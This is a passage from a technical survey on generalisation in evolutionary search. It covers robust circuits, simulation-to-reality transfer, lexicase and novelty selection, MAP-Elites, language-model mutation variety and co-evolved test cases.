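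He later built a version of this, the "Evolvatron", described in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He listed the conditions the circuit should tolerate, including temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing differences and position on the chip, then continued evolving the tone-detecting population on five chips held at the extremes of those conditions. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases, although the chips covered only a few of the possible combinations.

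Varying the inputs worked less well in another experiment on circuits. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, scoring candidates on only part of the 64-entry multiplication table. No general multiplier evolved, whether they used a fixed part of the table or a new random part in every generation.

The contrast probably arises because physical conditions usually change a circuit's behaviour gradually. A circuit that works at both ends of a temperature range will probably work in the middle, so a few extreme conditions can represent many others. In multiplication, a correct answer to 5 × 6 is little evidence that the same circuit will get 5 × 7 right.

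### Minimal simulations

Testing on real hardware is slow. Thompson's evaluations took five seconds each, and at that rate 250,000 take about two weeks. Walking robots also break. Most evolutionary roboticists therefore use simulators, which introduces the *reality gap*, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world. John Koza's group, for example, could not build the analogue circuits it had evolved in a standard simulator, because the simulator allowed extremely high currents.

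Adding noise to the simulator helps, but the amount matters. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot with three levels of simulated noise: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. The measured amount gave the best match between simulation and reality. With too much noise, controllers could evolve to rely on the noise and fail on a robot with less of it.

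Jakobi then set out a more deliberate method in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). The designer first decides which features of the world the behaviour may rely on. For a robot navigating a corridor, these might be how its wheels move it and how its sensors respond to nearby walls. The simulator models these features, with small variations from trial to trial so that a controller can't depend on their exact values. The simulator's other features are there only because the program needs some value for them. The designer randomises these other features heavily between trials, so that any controller relying on them will be unreliable.

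How much randomisation is enough? Suppose a controller that relies on some artefact of the simulator scores 1.0 when the artefact is present and 0.2 when it isn't, while one that ignores it always scores 0.8. If the artefact is present in a share $p$ of trials, relying on it pays when

$$p + 0.2(1-p) > 0.8,$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 75%. Randomising the feature in one trial out of ten would not deter selection from the artefact at all. Each candidate also needs several trials, or a lucky draw can let the unreliable controller win.

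This approach doesn't need an accurate simulator. In one of Jakobi's experiments, a robot had to drive down a corridor past a light, then turn at the junction towards the side where the light had been. The simulation was crude, but the evolved controllers worked on the real robot. He used the same method for a robot that distinguished shapes with a camera and for an eight-legged walking robot.

The method depends on the designer's list. If the list omits a feature that the behaviour needs, the task may become impossible. If the simulator contains an artefact that the designer hasn't noticed, the designer won't randomise it. Even when the list is right, a controller that must work under every condition may be slower or more cautious than one suited to the actual robot.

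### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, replaced some of the designer's judgement with a small number of real trials. They argued that fitness in simulation and success in reality often conflict, because the highest-scoring candidates tend to exploit whatever the simulator models badly. Their search therefore has two objectives: to maximise fitness in simulation and to minimise the difference between the robot's simulated and real behaviour.

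Measuring this difference for every candidate would mean running them all on the robot, which the simulator is meant to avoid. The search instead tests a few controllers on the robot and builds a model that predicts the difference for the rest, based on how similar their simulated behaviour is to that of the tested ones. As the search proceeds, it tests more controllers on the robot and updates the model.

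For example, suppose that real tests of two gaits missed the simulator's predictions by 2 cm and 20 cm. A new gait is at distance 1 from the first and 3 from the second, on some measure of how alike the behaviours are. Weighting each result by the inverse square of the distance gives an estimate of

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 20 \times \tfrac19}{1 + \tfrac19} = 3.8 \text{ cm}.$$

The search keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives, so a slightly slower gait with a predicted error of 4 cm can survive alongside a faster one with a predicted error of 20 cm. Someone must then choose between them.

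Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested this on a navigation task with a small wheeled robot and a walking task with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints. Both searches found controllers that performed and transferred well, with only about ten experiments on the real robot.

Unlike Jakobi's method, the approach handles simulator errors that nobody anticipated. But it favours behaviours that the simulator predicts correctly, so it penalises not only artefacts but also any gait that would be excellent on the real robot but that the simulator gets wrong. Because the second objective measures agreement with one robot in one place, it also doesn't make a controller tolerate a different floor.

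### Simulation-to-reality transfer since then

Most recent work on the reality gap trains controllers with reinforcement learning, but Jakobi's idea is still in use under the name *domain randomisation*. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

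Choosing what to randomise, and how widely, remains difficult. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose both the reward function and the randomisation ranges. These were competitive with human-designed ones on four-legged walking and object handling, and the same system trained a robot dog to balance on a yoga ball.

In 2025, fast whole-body movements were still hard to transfer from simulation to real robots. He, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *ASAP* that domain randomisation often makes humanoid robots too cautious for agile movements. They trained controllers in simulation, ran them on a real humanoid and used the recordings to learn a correction to the simulator. After further training in the corrected simulator, the controllers tracked movements more accurately than ones trained with domain randomisation. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used real trials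 to steer the search away from the simulator's errors, whereas *ASAP* uses them to reduce those errors. Both methods need the real robot for testing.

### How often the world should change

Conditions can vary between the trials of one candidate, as in a minimal simulation, or from one generation to the next. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2019) studied variation between generations in *Moderate Environmental Variation Across Generations Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*. They evolved controllers for a version of the double-pole problem, in which a cart must move back and forth to keep two poles of different lengths upright. In this study, the environment is the set of starting positions and speeds.

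Controllers evolved in environments that varied across generations did better than those evolved in a fixed environment. They did best when the environment stayed the same for several generations before changing. Changing it every generation worked less well, but still better than never changing it.

As with random subsets of cases, a fixed environment makes overfitting more likely and constant change makes selection noisier. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi give another reason why a moderate rate of change works better. At that rate, the population retained the most mutations that altered the controllers' behaviour, so later selection had more variation to act on. They also found this advantage when they compared searches with the same amount of computation. The best interval between changes probably depends on the problem, because it has to be long enough for a population to adapt and short enough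 to keep it from settling.

### Goals built from the same parts

So far, the task has stayed the same while the conditions varied. Biologists also study environments in which the task itself changes, and ask whether evolution in past environments can prepare a species for new ones.

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, evolved circuits with four inputs and one output. With $\oplus$ for "exactly one of the two is true", they alternated between two goals:

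$$(x \oplus y) \text{ AND } (z \oplus w), \qquad (x \oplus y) \text{ OR } (z \oplus w).$$

The task switched between two goals every 20 generations. They give the same answer on only 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal does no better than chance on the other.

With a fixed goal, evolution usually produced tangled circuits in which no part had a separate function. With alternating goals, the circuits became modular, with one part computing $x \oplus y$, another computing $z \oplus w$, and a third combining the results. A modular circuit can switch goals by changing the last part, which takes only a few mutations, whereas a tangled circuit may need changes throughout. After each switch, lineages that were close to a solution for the new goal recovered first and left more descendants, so modularity spread because it made recovery easier.

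Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether this also helps with goals that a population has never faced. They used logic circuits and models of RNA folding. Populations that had evolved under goals made from the same subgoals adapted quickly to new combinations of those subgoals, and to goals in which one subgoal was new. Random mutations in these populations were more likely to produce something useful, which is what *facilitated variation* means.

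This differs from the generalisation of a robot controller that works on a new floor. The circuit evolved for the first goal still fails on the second, but its descendants can reach a solution quickly. An engineer benefits from this only if evolution continues after the environment changes.

### A gene network with three environments

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) investigated when evolution generalises to new environments and when it overfits to past ones. Their model organism has 16 traits in four groups of four. Each group is like a part of an insect, such as its front wings or antennae. A group has 16 possible configurations, but only two are ever useful, for instance one for wings and one for no wings.

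An organism's genes consist of a list $G$ of starting values for the traits and a table $B$ of interactions, in which each entry determines how strongly one trait pushes another up or down during development. The adult traits $P$ result from applying these interactions repeatedly to the starting values. An environment is a target $S$, a list of 16 values that are each −1 or 1. The organism's fitness is

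$$f = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{P \cdot S}{16}\right) - \lambda c,$$

where $c$ is a cost of maintaining the interactions and $\lambda$ sets its importance. If every adult trait is exactly −1 or 1, the first term is the share of traits that match the target.

The model keeps one genotype, which represents the population average, and accepts a mutation only if it raises fitness in the current environment. The interactions change much more slowly than the starting values. The class contains eight targets, counting a target and its exact opposite as one, and all of them combine the same useful configurations. Selection uses only three of them, in turn. To see what the network has learned, Kouvaris and colleagues kept the evolved interactions, drew 5,000 random sets of starting values and recorded which adults developed. A network that has learned the class should produce all eight targets equally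 often and nothing else.

They first left out the cost and varied how long each environment lasted, in runs of 24 million generations.

| Generations per environment | What the evolved network produced |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three unseen members of the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
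| 4 million | The first target only |

With very fast switching, the network settled on each body part's most common configuration across the three targets. With very slow switching, it specialised so much in the early environments that it couldn't adapt to later ones. Intermediate rates were best, but no rate produced the whole class.

The number of generations can't be compared with those in the pole-balancing or circuit experiments, because mutations to the interactions here are tiny.

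### Noise and the cost of connections

Kouvaris and colleagues then fixed the interval at 20,000 generations and tried three additions. One added random noise to the target in every generation. The other two penalised interactions, either by the average square of their strengths (*weak-connection*) or by their average absolute strength (*sparse-connection*). The table shows how the error on the whole class changed over time.

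| Condition | Error on the whole class |
| --- | --- |
| No addition | Fell, then rose |
| Noisy targets | Fell further, then eventually rose |
| Weak-connection cost | Fell and stayed low |
| Sparse-connection cost | Fell to zero |

In the first condition, the fit to the three past environments kept improving after the error on the class had started to rise, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Noise delayed overfitting but didn't prevent it. The weak-connection cost had roughly the same effect as stopping the run at the best moment. Only the sparse-connection cost produced all eight targets, including one that never appeared under the other conditions.

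A small calculation suggests why the two costs differ. Two traits in the same body part have the same relationship in all three environments, so their product averages 1 or −1. For traits in different body parts, the product can be 1 in some environments and −1 in others. The average of three such values can't be zero, and is usually 1/3 or −1/3, even if the body parts are independent in the class as a whole. These correlations arise by chance because there are only three environments.

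Suppose interaction strengths average 1 within body parts and about 0.34 between them. Penalising the square of each strength shrinks all interactions by the same proportion. Halving them leaves 0.5 within body parts and 0.17 between them, so the accidental links remain. Penalising absolute strength subtracts the same amount from each interaction, stopping at zero. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.5 within body parts and nothing between them, so the parts can vary independently.

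The sparse-connection cost worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, including $\lambda = 0.22$, but at $\lambda = 0.4$ the network learned nothing. The noise worked well over a narrower range.

In a final test, the researchers held the interactions fixed and let only the starting values evolve towards each of the eight targets. Organisms whose interactions had evolved with noise or a cost reached the targets sooner than those from the plain condition, and the sparse-connection cost gave the clearest improvement. In the other conditions, development could no longer produce one of the targets, so evolution never reached it.

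### Generalisation without foresight

In the model, natural selection can produce such an organism without anticipating future environments. A mutation survives only if it raises current fitness, and each connection carries an immediate fitness penalty. The interactions that remain are those that were useful in several past environments, and they also help in a new environment if it has the same regularities.

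Varied environments can therefore lead evolution to generalise only if future environments share structure with past ones and the past ones displayed that structure. If two body parts had happened to change together in all three environments, the correlation between them would have been as strong as one within a body part. A penalty on connections could not have distinguished the two kinds of correlation, and the network would probably have lost the ability to vary the parts separately.

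Learning a regularity also slows adaptation once the regularity ends. The sparse network reduces the possible adults from $2^{16}$, or 65,536, to 16, namely the eight targets and their opposites. Suppose a new environment favours half-sized wings, one of the 14 configurations that were never useful. A network with no history could develop them from suitable starting values, but the one that generalised perfectly would have to change its interactions first, which is slow. Similarly, Thompson's five chips and a randomised simulator prepare a candidate for the kinds of variation they contain, but not necessarily for others.

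### Objections from evolutionary biology

*Evolutionary Connectionism*, which develops the theory behind this model, claims that the link between learning and evolution is "much more than a superficial analogy". The mathematical correspondence may well hold in the model, but there are several reasons to doubt that real organisms evolved this way.

Michael Lynch argued in *The Frailty of Adaptive Hypotheses for the Origins of Organismal Complexity* (2007) that biologists too readily explain features such as modularity and evolvability as products of selection. Mutation and random drift can also produce complex gene networks, especially in small populations. A simulation in which selection produces modularity shows that this can happen, but doesn't rule out these alternatives.

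Drift is a particular problem for the model because the model accepts any improvement, however small. With $\lambda = 0.22$, no single mutation to the interactions can change the cost term by more than about 6 parts in a million. In a real population, chance outweighs selection on differences smaller than roughly 1 divided by the effective population size. Even for the largest of these reductions in cost, selection would outweigh chance only in populations of well over 100,000. Larger mutations would lower that threshold, but the model doesn't show whether they would lead to the same result.

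It is also uncertain how often natural environments change in the required way. Seasons and hosts recur, and many call for familiar functions in new combinations, but Kashtan and Alon, like Kouvaris and colleagues, deliberately chose goals with shared subgoals. Modularity may not require varied environments. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that networks evolved for a fixed goal became modular when selection penalised connections.

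Finally, selection often removes the variation that future adaptation would need. Kouvaris and colleagues acknowledge that where selection can control variation, it nearly always reduces it, because reliably developing the currently best form has an immediate benefit. In their plain condition, organisms became less able to produce new members of the class the longer they evolved. An engineer can stop the run when this happens or tune the penalty on connections, but in nature the organism's chemistry determines that penalty.

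## Scoring cases separately and rewarding novelty

Selection can remove variation that a search will need later, especially when it is based on an average score. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list. Test cases 1, 2 and 3 are ordinary lists, and case 4 is an empty list, on which many programs crash. The population contains three candidates.

| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total |
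| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| B | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |

A general program has to handle the empty list, and only B does. A child with B's check for an empty list and A's sorting code would pass all four cases. But B has the lowest total, so it wins only 1/9 of tournaments between two randomly drawn candidates, while A wins 5/9 and C wins 3/9. In tournaments of seven, B wins about once in 2,200, and C wins 127 times as often as B, although A passes every case that C passes.

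### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection never adds up the results. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes the procedure for choosing one parent:

1. Shuffle the cases and put the whole population in a pool.
2. Keep only the candidates in the pool that do best on the first case.
3. Do the same with the next case, and continue until one candidate remains. If several remain after the last case, pick one at random.

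The search reshuffles the cases each time it selects a parent. In the example, case 4 comes first a quarter of the time, and then only B survives. If case 3 comes first, only A survives. If case 1 or 2 comes first, A and C both survive until case 3 eliminates C, since they both fail case 4. Lexicase therefore picks A with probability 3/4, B with probability 1/4 and C never.

C's exclusion follows from a general rule. If one candidate is at least as good as another on every case and better on at least one, the better candidate stays in the pool as long as the weaker one does and eventually eliminates it.

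Lexicase protects B because B does something no other candidate does. If B had merely stored the right output for case 4, it would be chosen as a parent just as often. Lexicase can likewise protect a candidate that fits a measurement error in one row of a data table. It preserves partial solutions, but it can't distinguish them from memorised outputs.

Lexicase selection can also discard a good generalist. Suppose three specialists each score 1 on their own case and 0 on the other two, while a fourth candidate scores 0.9 on all three. Whichever case comes first, a specialist wins, so the fourth candidate never becomes a parent. This matters most in symbolic regression, where exact ties between errors are rare and the first case usually decides which candidate is selected. A variant called ε-lexicase keeps every candidate within a tolerance ε of the best. With a tolerance of 0.15, the generalist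 and one specialist survive the first case, and the specialist drops out on the second, so the generalist always wins.

### Results on unseen cases

Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector compared selection methods on 29 introductory programming exercises in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (2015). A run succeeded only if it produced a program that passed all the search cases and a larger set of unseen ones. In one exercise, the program must replace the spaces in a text with line breaks and count the other characters. About half of the 100 lexicase runs solved it, compared with fewer than one in ten with tournament selection. Lexicase has often done better in later comparisons on similar problems too.

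In these counts, a run can fail either because it never finds a program that passes the search cases or because the program it finds fails on unseen cases. A higher success rate therefore shows that lexicase produces general programs more often, but not that it reduces overfitting.

*Down-sampled* lexicase applies the same procedure to a new random subset of the cases each generation. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) explains that the saved computation can be used for more generations or a larger population. In *PSB2* (2021), Helmuth and Peter Kelly tested a second set of exercises and found that down-sampling raised the success rate on Fizz Buzz, a children's counting game, from about a quarter of runs to about three-quarters with the same number of program executions.

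Down-sampling weakens the protection of specialists. If each generation of the sorting example uses two of the four cases, B still supplies a quarter of the parents on average, but it supplies none in the half of generations that leave out case 4. C now supplies a sixth of the parents, because case 3 is often missing too. *An Exploration of Exploration* cites an earlier study that found the same kind of damage to specialists in program synthesis, but no evidence that overall diversity fell.

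*Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) tries to fill the subset with cases that different groups of candidates pass. If the same candidates pass two cases, as A and C do with cases 1 and 2, the second case adds no information. *Particularity* (2023) attributes the method's benefit to better coverage of the cases over the whole run.

In symbolic regression, changing the cases may provide most of the benefit of scoring them separately. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) combined ε-lexicase and ordinary tournament selection with random and informed down-sampling. Down-sampling improved generalisation, more so for tournaments than for ε-lexicase, and made the tournament populations more diverse. Tournament selection with down-sampling performed about as well as ε-lexicase and ran considerably faster. This result may not carry over to program synthesis, where a program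 can fail completely on one kind of input.

### Novelty search

Lexicase still rewards candidates for passing cases. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed *novelty search*, which ignores the goal during selection and instead rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

They were motivated by *deception*, where getting closer to a goal by the usual measure leads away from a solution. In their Hard Maze, a dead end lies just below the goal. A search that rewards robots for finishing near the goal fills up with robots stuck there, because any robot that turns back towards the correct route gets a lower score. *Evolution Through the Search for Novelty* (2011) discusses a related view from biology, that strong selection can filter out every departure from a locally optimal behaviour.

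Novelty search has three ingredients. The designer chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it is usually the position where the robot ended up. An *archive* stores some of the behaviours that the search has already found, so that candidates can't earn novelty by returning to old ones. The novelty of candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the population and the archive:

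$$\rho(x) = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose that $k = 2$ and four robots end at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (6, 8). The first robot's two neighbours are each 1 unit away, so its novelty is 1. The fourth robot's nearest neighbours are 9.2 and 9.4 units away, which gives it a novelty of 9.3. It will probably become a parent even if it ended up further from the goal than the other three.

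Lehman and Stanley argue that robots soon need skills to behave in new ways, in reply to the common objection that novelty search must be close to random. The first robots can do something new by crashing into different walls, but once the search has recorded those crashes, a robot has to avoid walls to reach a new place, and later it has to get through doorways. If this is right, novelty search should produce robots with skills that also work elsewhere.

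### Moving robots to a new maze

Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, tested this prediction. They used novelty search to evolve 50 neural networks that solved the Hard Maze, and evolved another 50 solvers with a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. All 50 novelty search runs succeeded, while the goal-based search needed 306 runs to produce its 50 solvers. For comparison, they made 50 random networks and another 50 with as many neurons as the evolved ones.

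They then put all these networks in a maze with sides more than twice as long. A robot that replayed its route from the Hard Maze would have hit a wall almost immediately. Without any further evolution, the networks from novelty search covered significantly more of the new maze than either kind of random network. Velez and Clune then placed a goal at one of 14 locations and continued with novelty search. Populations that started from the networks from novelty search reached the goal sooner than populations that started from simple random networks, and the difference was significant for 10 of the 14 locations.

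But the networks from the ordinary search did about as well, with no significant difference in the area they covered or in how quickly their descendants reached the goals. The experiment therefore counters the objection that novelty search is random, but gives no evidence that it produces more general skills than a search with a goal. All 100 evolved networks had already solved the Hard Maze, which may require much the same skills whichever criterion guides the search. Novelty search's clear advantage was in finding networks that solved the maze.

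### Unseen trails and starting points

In *Novelty-based Fitness*, Doucette and Heywood (2010) evolved programs on the Santa Fe ant trail and tested them on 100 unseen trails with similar gaps and turns. They did 500 runs with each of four fitness measures: food eaten, two versions of novelty, and an average of food and novelty. At the end of each run, they chose the program that ate the most food on the original trail. The table gives the figures from Doucette's thesis, *Novelty-Based Fitness Measures in Genetic Programming* (2010). The first two columns show the difference from the search that rewarded only food.

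| Fitness | Original trail | Unseen trails | Reported gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food eaten | – | – | 31 |
| Average of food and novelty | −7 | no significant difference | 24 |
| Novelty, archive of fixed size | −10 | −3 | 21 |
| Novelty, growing archive | −13 | −6 | 27 |

If all the figures are percentage points, the first two columns imply a gap of about 24 for each of the last three rows, so the ranking among those rows is doubtful. All three have a smaller gap than the search that rewarded food, but only because the programs did worse on the original trail, not because they did better on unseen ones. For someone who needs an ant for new trails, the only benefit of the smaller gap is a less misleading estimate of how well the ant will do.

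Novelty search did much better in a maze experiment. In *Generalization in Maze Navigation Using Grammatical Evolution and Novelty Search*, Urbano, Naredo and Trujillo (2014) evolved short programs to reach a fixed target. They evolved them on 12 combinations of starting position and direction and tested them on 100 others. They ran each method 100 times, and a program could make up to 500 moves.

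| Method | Runs that solved all 12 search cases | Runs that solved all 100 unseen cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty search | 61 | 41 |
| Closeness to the target | 22 | 13 |
| Random search | 1 | 0 |

Novelty search produced a general program about three times as often as the ordinary search, mostly because it solved the search cases more often. Assuming every program that solved the unseen cases had also solved the search cases, about 67% of novelty search's successful programs were general, compared with 59% for the ordinary search. With so few successes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

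Novelty had a clearer advantage in the same paper's searches with a single starting point. Over the six starting points that the researchers identified as difficult, 53 of the 600 successful novelty runs (9%) produced a program that solved all 100 unseen cases, compared with 17 of the 409 successful runs (4%) of the ordinary search. Novelty may therefore have made solutions more likely to be general, but most were still specific to their one starting point. With the six easier starting points, general programs were very rare under either method. When programs could make only 100 moves, no method produced a general program, because many starting points leave too little time to explore.

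In a follow-up, *The training set and generalization in grammatical evolution for autonomous agent navigation*, Naredo, Urbano and Trujillo (2017) varied the size of the training set, how they chose it, and whether it changed every generation. Ordinary search needed larger training sets and did worse when the set changed every generation. Novelty search found general programs in nearly all the conditions. This suggests that the trouble with constantly changing cases, described earlier, depends on the selection criterion as well as on the cases. In *General controllers evolved through grammatical evolution with a divergent search*, Naredo, Ryan and colleagues (2020) report that novelty search with only six training samples from a simple environment produced programs that worked in harder ones.

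These are all navigation tasks, in which reaching new places is close to what the user wants. This gives novelty an advantage that it may not have in other tasks, such as predicting a drug's toxicity.

### What counts as a different behaviour

A new behaviour does not necessarily generalise. If novelty is measured by a robot's final position, a robot that senses walls and one that replays a list of moves get the same novelty score whenever they stop in the same place. The score therefore does not favour the robot that would also cope with a different maze.

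Stanton and Clune (2016), in *Curiosity Search*, showed that the way a robot's behaviour is described strongly affects how much it explores. Their mazes had doors of up to four colours, and a robot needed a separate neural network output to open each colour. When the description was the robot's final position, the population as a whole explored everywhere, but a typical robot explored only one branch. A robot could count as novel by ending further west than any other, and it would gain nothing by exploring the east first. In four of the five mazes, even the best robots explored less than half the area. When the description was the robot's whole path, the best robots in those mazes explored significantly more.

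A more detailed description isn't always better. In the ant trail experiment, the description was a list of the 89 pieces of food in the order the ant ate them. If one ant eats everything and another takes the same path but misses the first piece, every later piece moves up one place in the second ant's list. The two lists then differ in all 89 entries, so the novelty score counts nearly identical ants as completely different.

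Long descriptions also give candidates a huge number of useless ways to be new. In a second experiment, Doucette trained candidates on many trails or mazes instead of one, using a different kind of genetic programming in which a candidate could be a team of small programs. On unseen trails, the search that rewarded food scored 33 percentage points higher than the one that rewarded novelty. On unseen mazes, where the description was just the robot's final position, there was no significant difference. He suggests that the number of possible behaviours may explain this, since a final position has two coordinates and the list of food has 89 entries. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is a conjecture.

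The description Urbano and colleagues used with 12 starting points is a useful compromise. It lists where the robot ended up from each point, so it records how one program responds to a range of situations in only 24 numbers, all related to the task.

Another option is to reward breadth within one candidate's lifetime. Stanton and Clune's *curiosity search* gives a robot a point for each part of the maze it visits and each door it opens, regardless of what other robots have done. Its robots explored at least as much as those from path-based novelty search in every maze, and significantly more overall. Robots evolved with both criteria did best, exploring 75% to 98% of each maze.

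The differences were smaller when the researchers tested robots evolved in one maze in the other four, without further evolution. In these tests, curiosity search and path-based novelty search did not differ significantly overall, and the combination explored about 10% more than any other method. A robot can therefore explore its own maze very thoroughly without having the same advantage in a new one.

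### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity* methods collect many kinds of solution and try to make each one good. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells. The search picks a candidate from an occupied cell, mutates it, and measures the child's behaviour and score. It stores the child in the cell matching its behaviour if that cell is empty or if the child scores higher than the current occupant, which it then replaces.

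For the ant trail, the cells could represent how often a program uses its food sensor. One cell might hold a program that replays a fixed route and eats all 89 pieces, and another might hold a program that follows the food and eats 80. Selection by total score would soon eliminate the second program, but MAP-Elites keeps it because programs compete only with others in the same cell.

The method still scores every candidate on the search cases, so it doesn't prevent overfitting within a cell. The occupant is the best of all the candidates that landed there, which inflates its score through the winner's curse. A user who then picks the highest score in the whole collection gets the replayed route after all. The collection helps only if unseen cases, or some other information, guide the final choice. (Designers can also fill the cells with difficult test cases instead of solutions, as the next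 section describes.)

Stanton and Clune included a search based on MAP-Elites as an example of extreme specialisation. It divided each maze into tiles and kept the robot that finished closest to the centre of each tile. As they expected, its robots explored the least of any method in the maze where they evolved. But in the four new mazes, its robots explored more than those from either curiosity search or path-based novelty search. Stanton and Clune suspect that the MAP-Elites robots had evolved to move in very straight lines, which suited the straight corridors near the new starting points. If so, the robots transferred well because their narrow habit happened to suit the test mazes. Four mazes are too few to rule out similar luck for the other methods.

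### Variety when a language model writes the candidates

All these criteria select among the candidates that variation produces, so if a language model keeps writing the same few programs, there is little to select from.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured how much variety a language model supplies without selection. They had the model change a program, then change the result, and so on in a chain of 300 steps. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language with conditions, loops and a few movements. The researchers counted the distinct programs in each chain and the distinct *skeletons*, the structures that remain when details such as "left" or "right" are ignored. In formulas, x · x + x and x · x + 3 would share a skeleton.

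Across 150 chains with 50 differently worded prompts, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced a median of about 10 skeletons in 300 steps, and fewer than 20 in 87% of the chains. Random mutation, which replaced a randomly chosen part of the program, produced about 143 per chain. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The number of skeletons depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A prompt that asked for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140, about as many as random mutation, while one that asked for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. The second result is less surprising given that a model that keeps a program's structure is following the prompt, whereas random mutation could replace large parts of a program in one step. The researchers also found that prompts with similar meanings could give very different results, so it is hard to predict which will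 work.

Models differed just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. Each combination of model and prompt had only one chain, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

It is unclear how much this matters for generalisation, because Gurkan and colleagues measured only the form of the programs. Programs that share a skeleton can behave very differently, while x · x + x and x · (x + 1) behave identically despite having different skeletons. Selection might also push a search out of these loops. A model that keeps returning to the kind of code people write could even reduce overfitting, as some of the researchers cited earlier have argued, but it would never reach solutions with an unfamiliar structure.

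Few studies test diversity on held-out tasks, but Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) did so with GEPA, a framework they used to evolve prompts. GEPA removes any candidate that another matches or beats on every case, then chooses parents in proportion to the number of cases on which they have the best score. In the sorting example, this gives A a probability of 3/4 and B 1/4, as lexicase does. With a small open model, test scores averaged about 6 percentage points higher under this rule than when the prompt with the best average score was always the one rewritten.

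This is direct evidence that scoring cases separately can improve results on unseen cases when a language model drives the search. The evidence comes from prompts, so it may not carry over to programs or harnesses. The comparison also doesn't show whether the improvement came from a smaller generalisation gap or a better search, and the lexicase results have the same problem.

### Creativity and variety

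People usually call a solution creative if it is both new and useful, but none of these criteria rewards that combination. Lexicase gives no credit for newness, since an exact copy of A is as likely to become a parent as A itself. Novelty search rewards newness but not usefulness, so a robot scores well if it crashes into a wall that no other robot has reached. MAP-Elites comes closest, because it rewards both filling an empty cell and improving on the solution in a filled one. But the designer defines the cells in advance, and an empty cell accepts any candidate, however bad.

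These methods preserve variety from which a general solution may come, but recognising that solution requires a separate criterion. In the ant trail experiment, the criterion was the amount of food eaten on the original trail, which is a poor guide to performance on other trails.

A varied set of solutions can also be useful even if no single one generalises. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in simulation to build a collection of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. When they damaged the real robot, for example by breaking a leg, it tried a few gaits, used the results to predict which others might work, and found a working gait in less than two minutes. Most of the stored gaits were useless for any given injury. The robot could adapt because the collection was varied and it could test gaits on its own damaged body.

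## Tests that evolve with the solutions

In most of the searches described so far, the test cases either stayed the same or changed regardless of how the candidates performed. In *co-evolution*, the tests are a second evolving population. A candidate gains fitness by passing tests, and a test gains fitness by making candidates fail, so the tests shift towards whatever the current candidates get wrong.

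In the earlier search for x² + x, suppose the possible tests are the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The stored table of four answers passes the tests 0, 1, 2 and 3, so those tests score nothing and die out. The test 7 scores a point for every copy of the table, because the table fails it. A mutation that adds the right answer for 7 helps only until tests such as 8 or −5 replace it, whereas a formula that is right for every number passes those tests too.

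Like random generation of cases, co-evolution needs an automatic way to mark new tests. Most of its other problems arise because it rewards tests for being difficult, and difficult tests aren't always useful.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, introduced the idea of evolving tests alongside solutions, using sorting networks. A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the values at two given positions if they are out of order. For three values, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any input. For 16 values, mathematicians had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and nobody had improved on that by the time of Hillis's paper.

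Hillis evolved 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, where each mated with its neighbours. He started them all with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best known networks, scored them on the share of sample inputs they sorted, and let the better half reproduce. The best correct network had 65 comparisons. Runs tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, and most tests soon became so easy that they no longer distinguished one network from another.

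He then added a "parasite", a group of 10 to 20 inputs, to each square of the grid. A parasite's fitness was the number of its inputs that the network in the same square failed to sort. Whenever one flawed design became common, parasites that exposed its flaw multiplied. With parasites, the best network had 61 comparisons, and runs showed no tendency to get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations.

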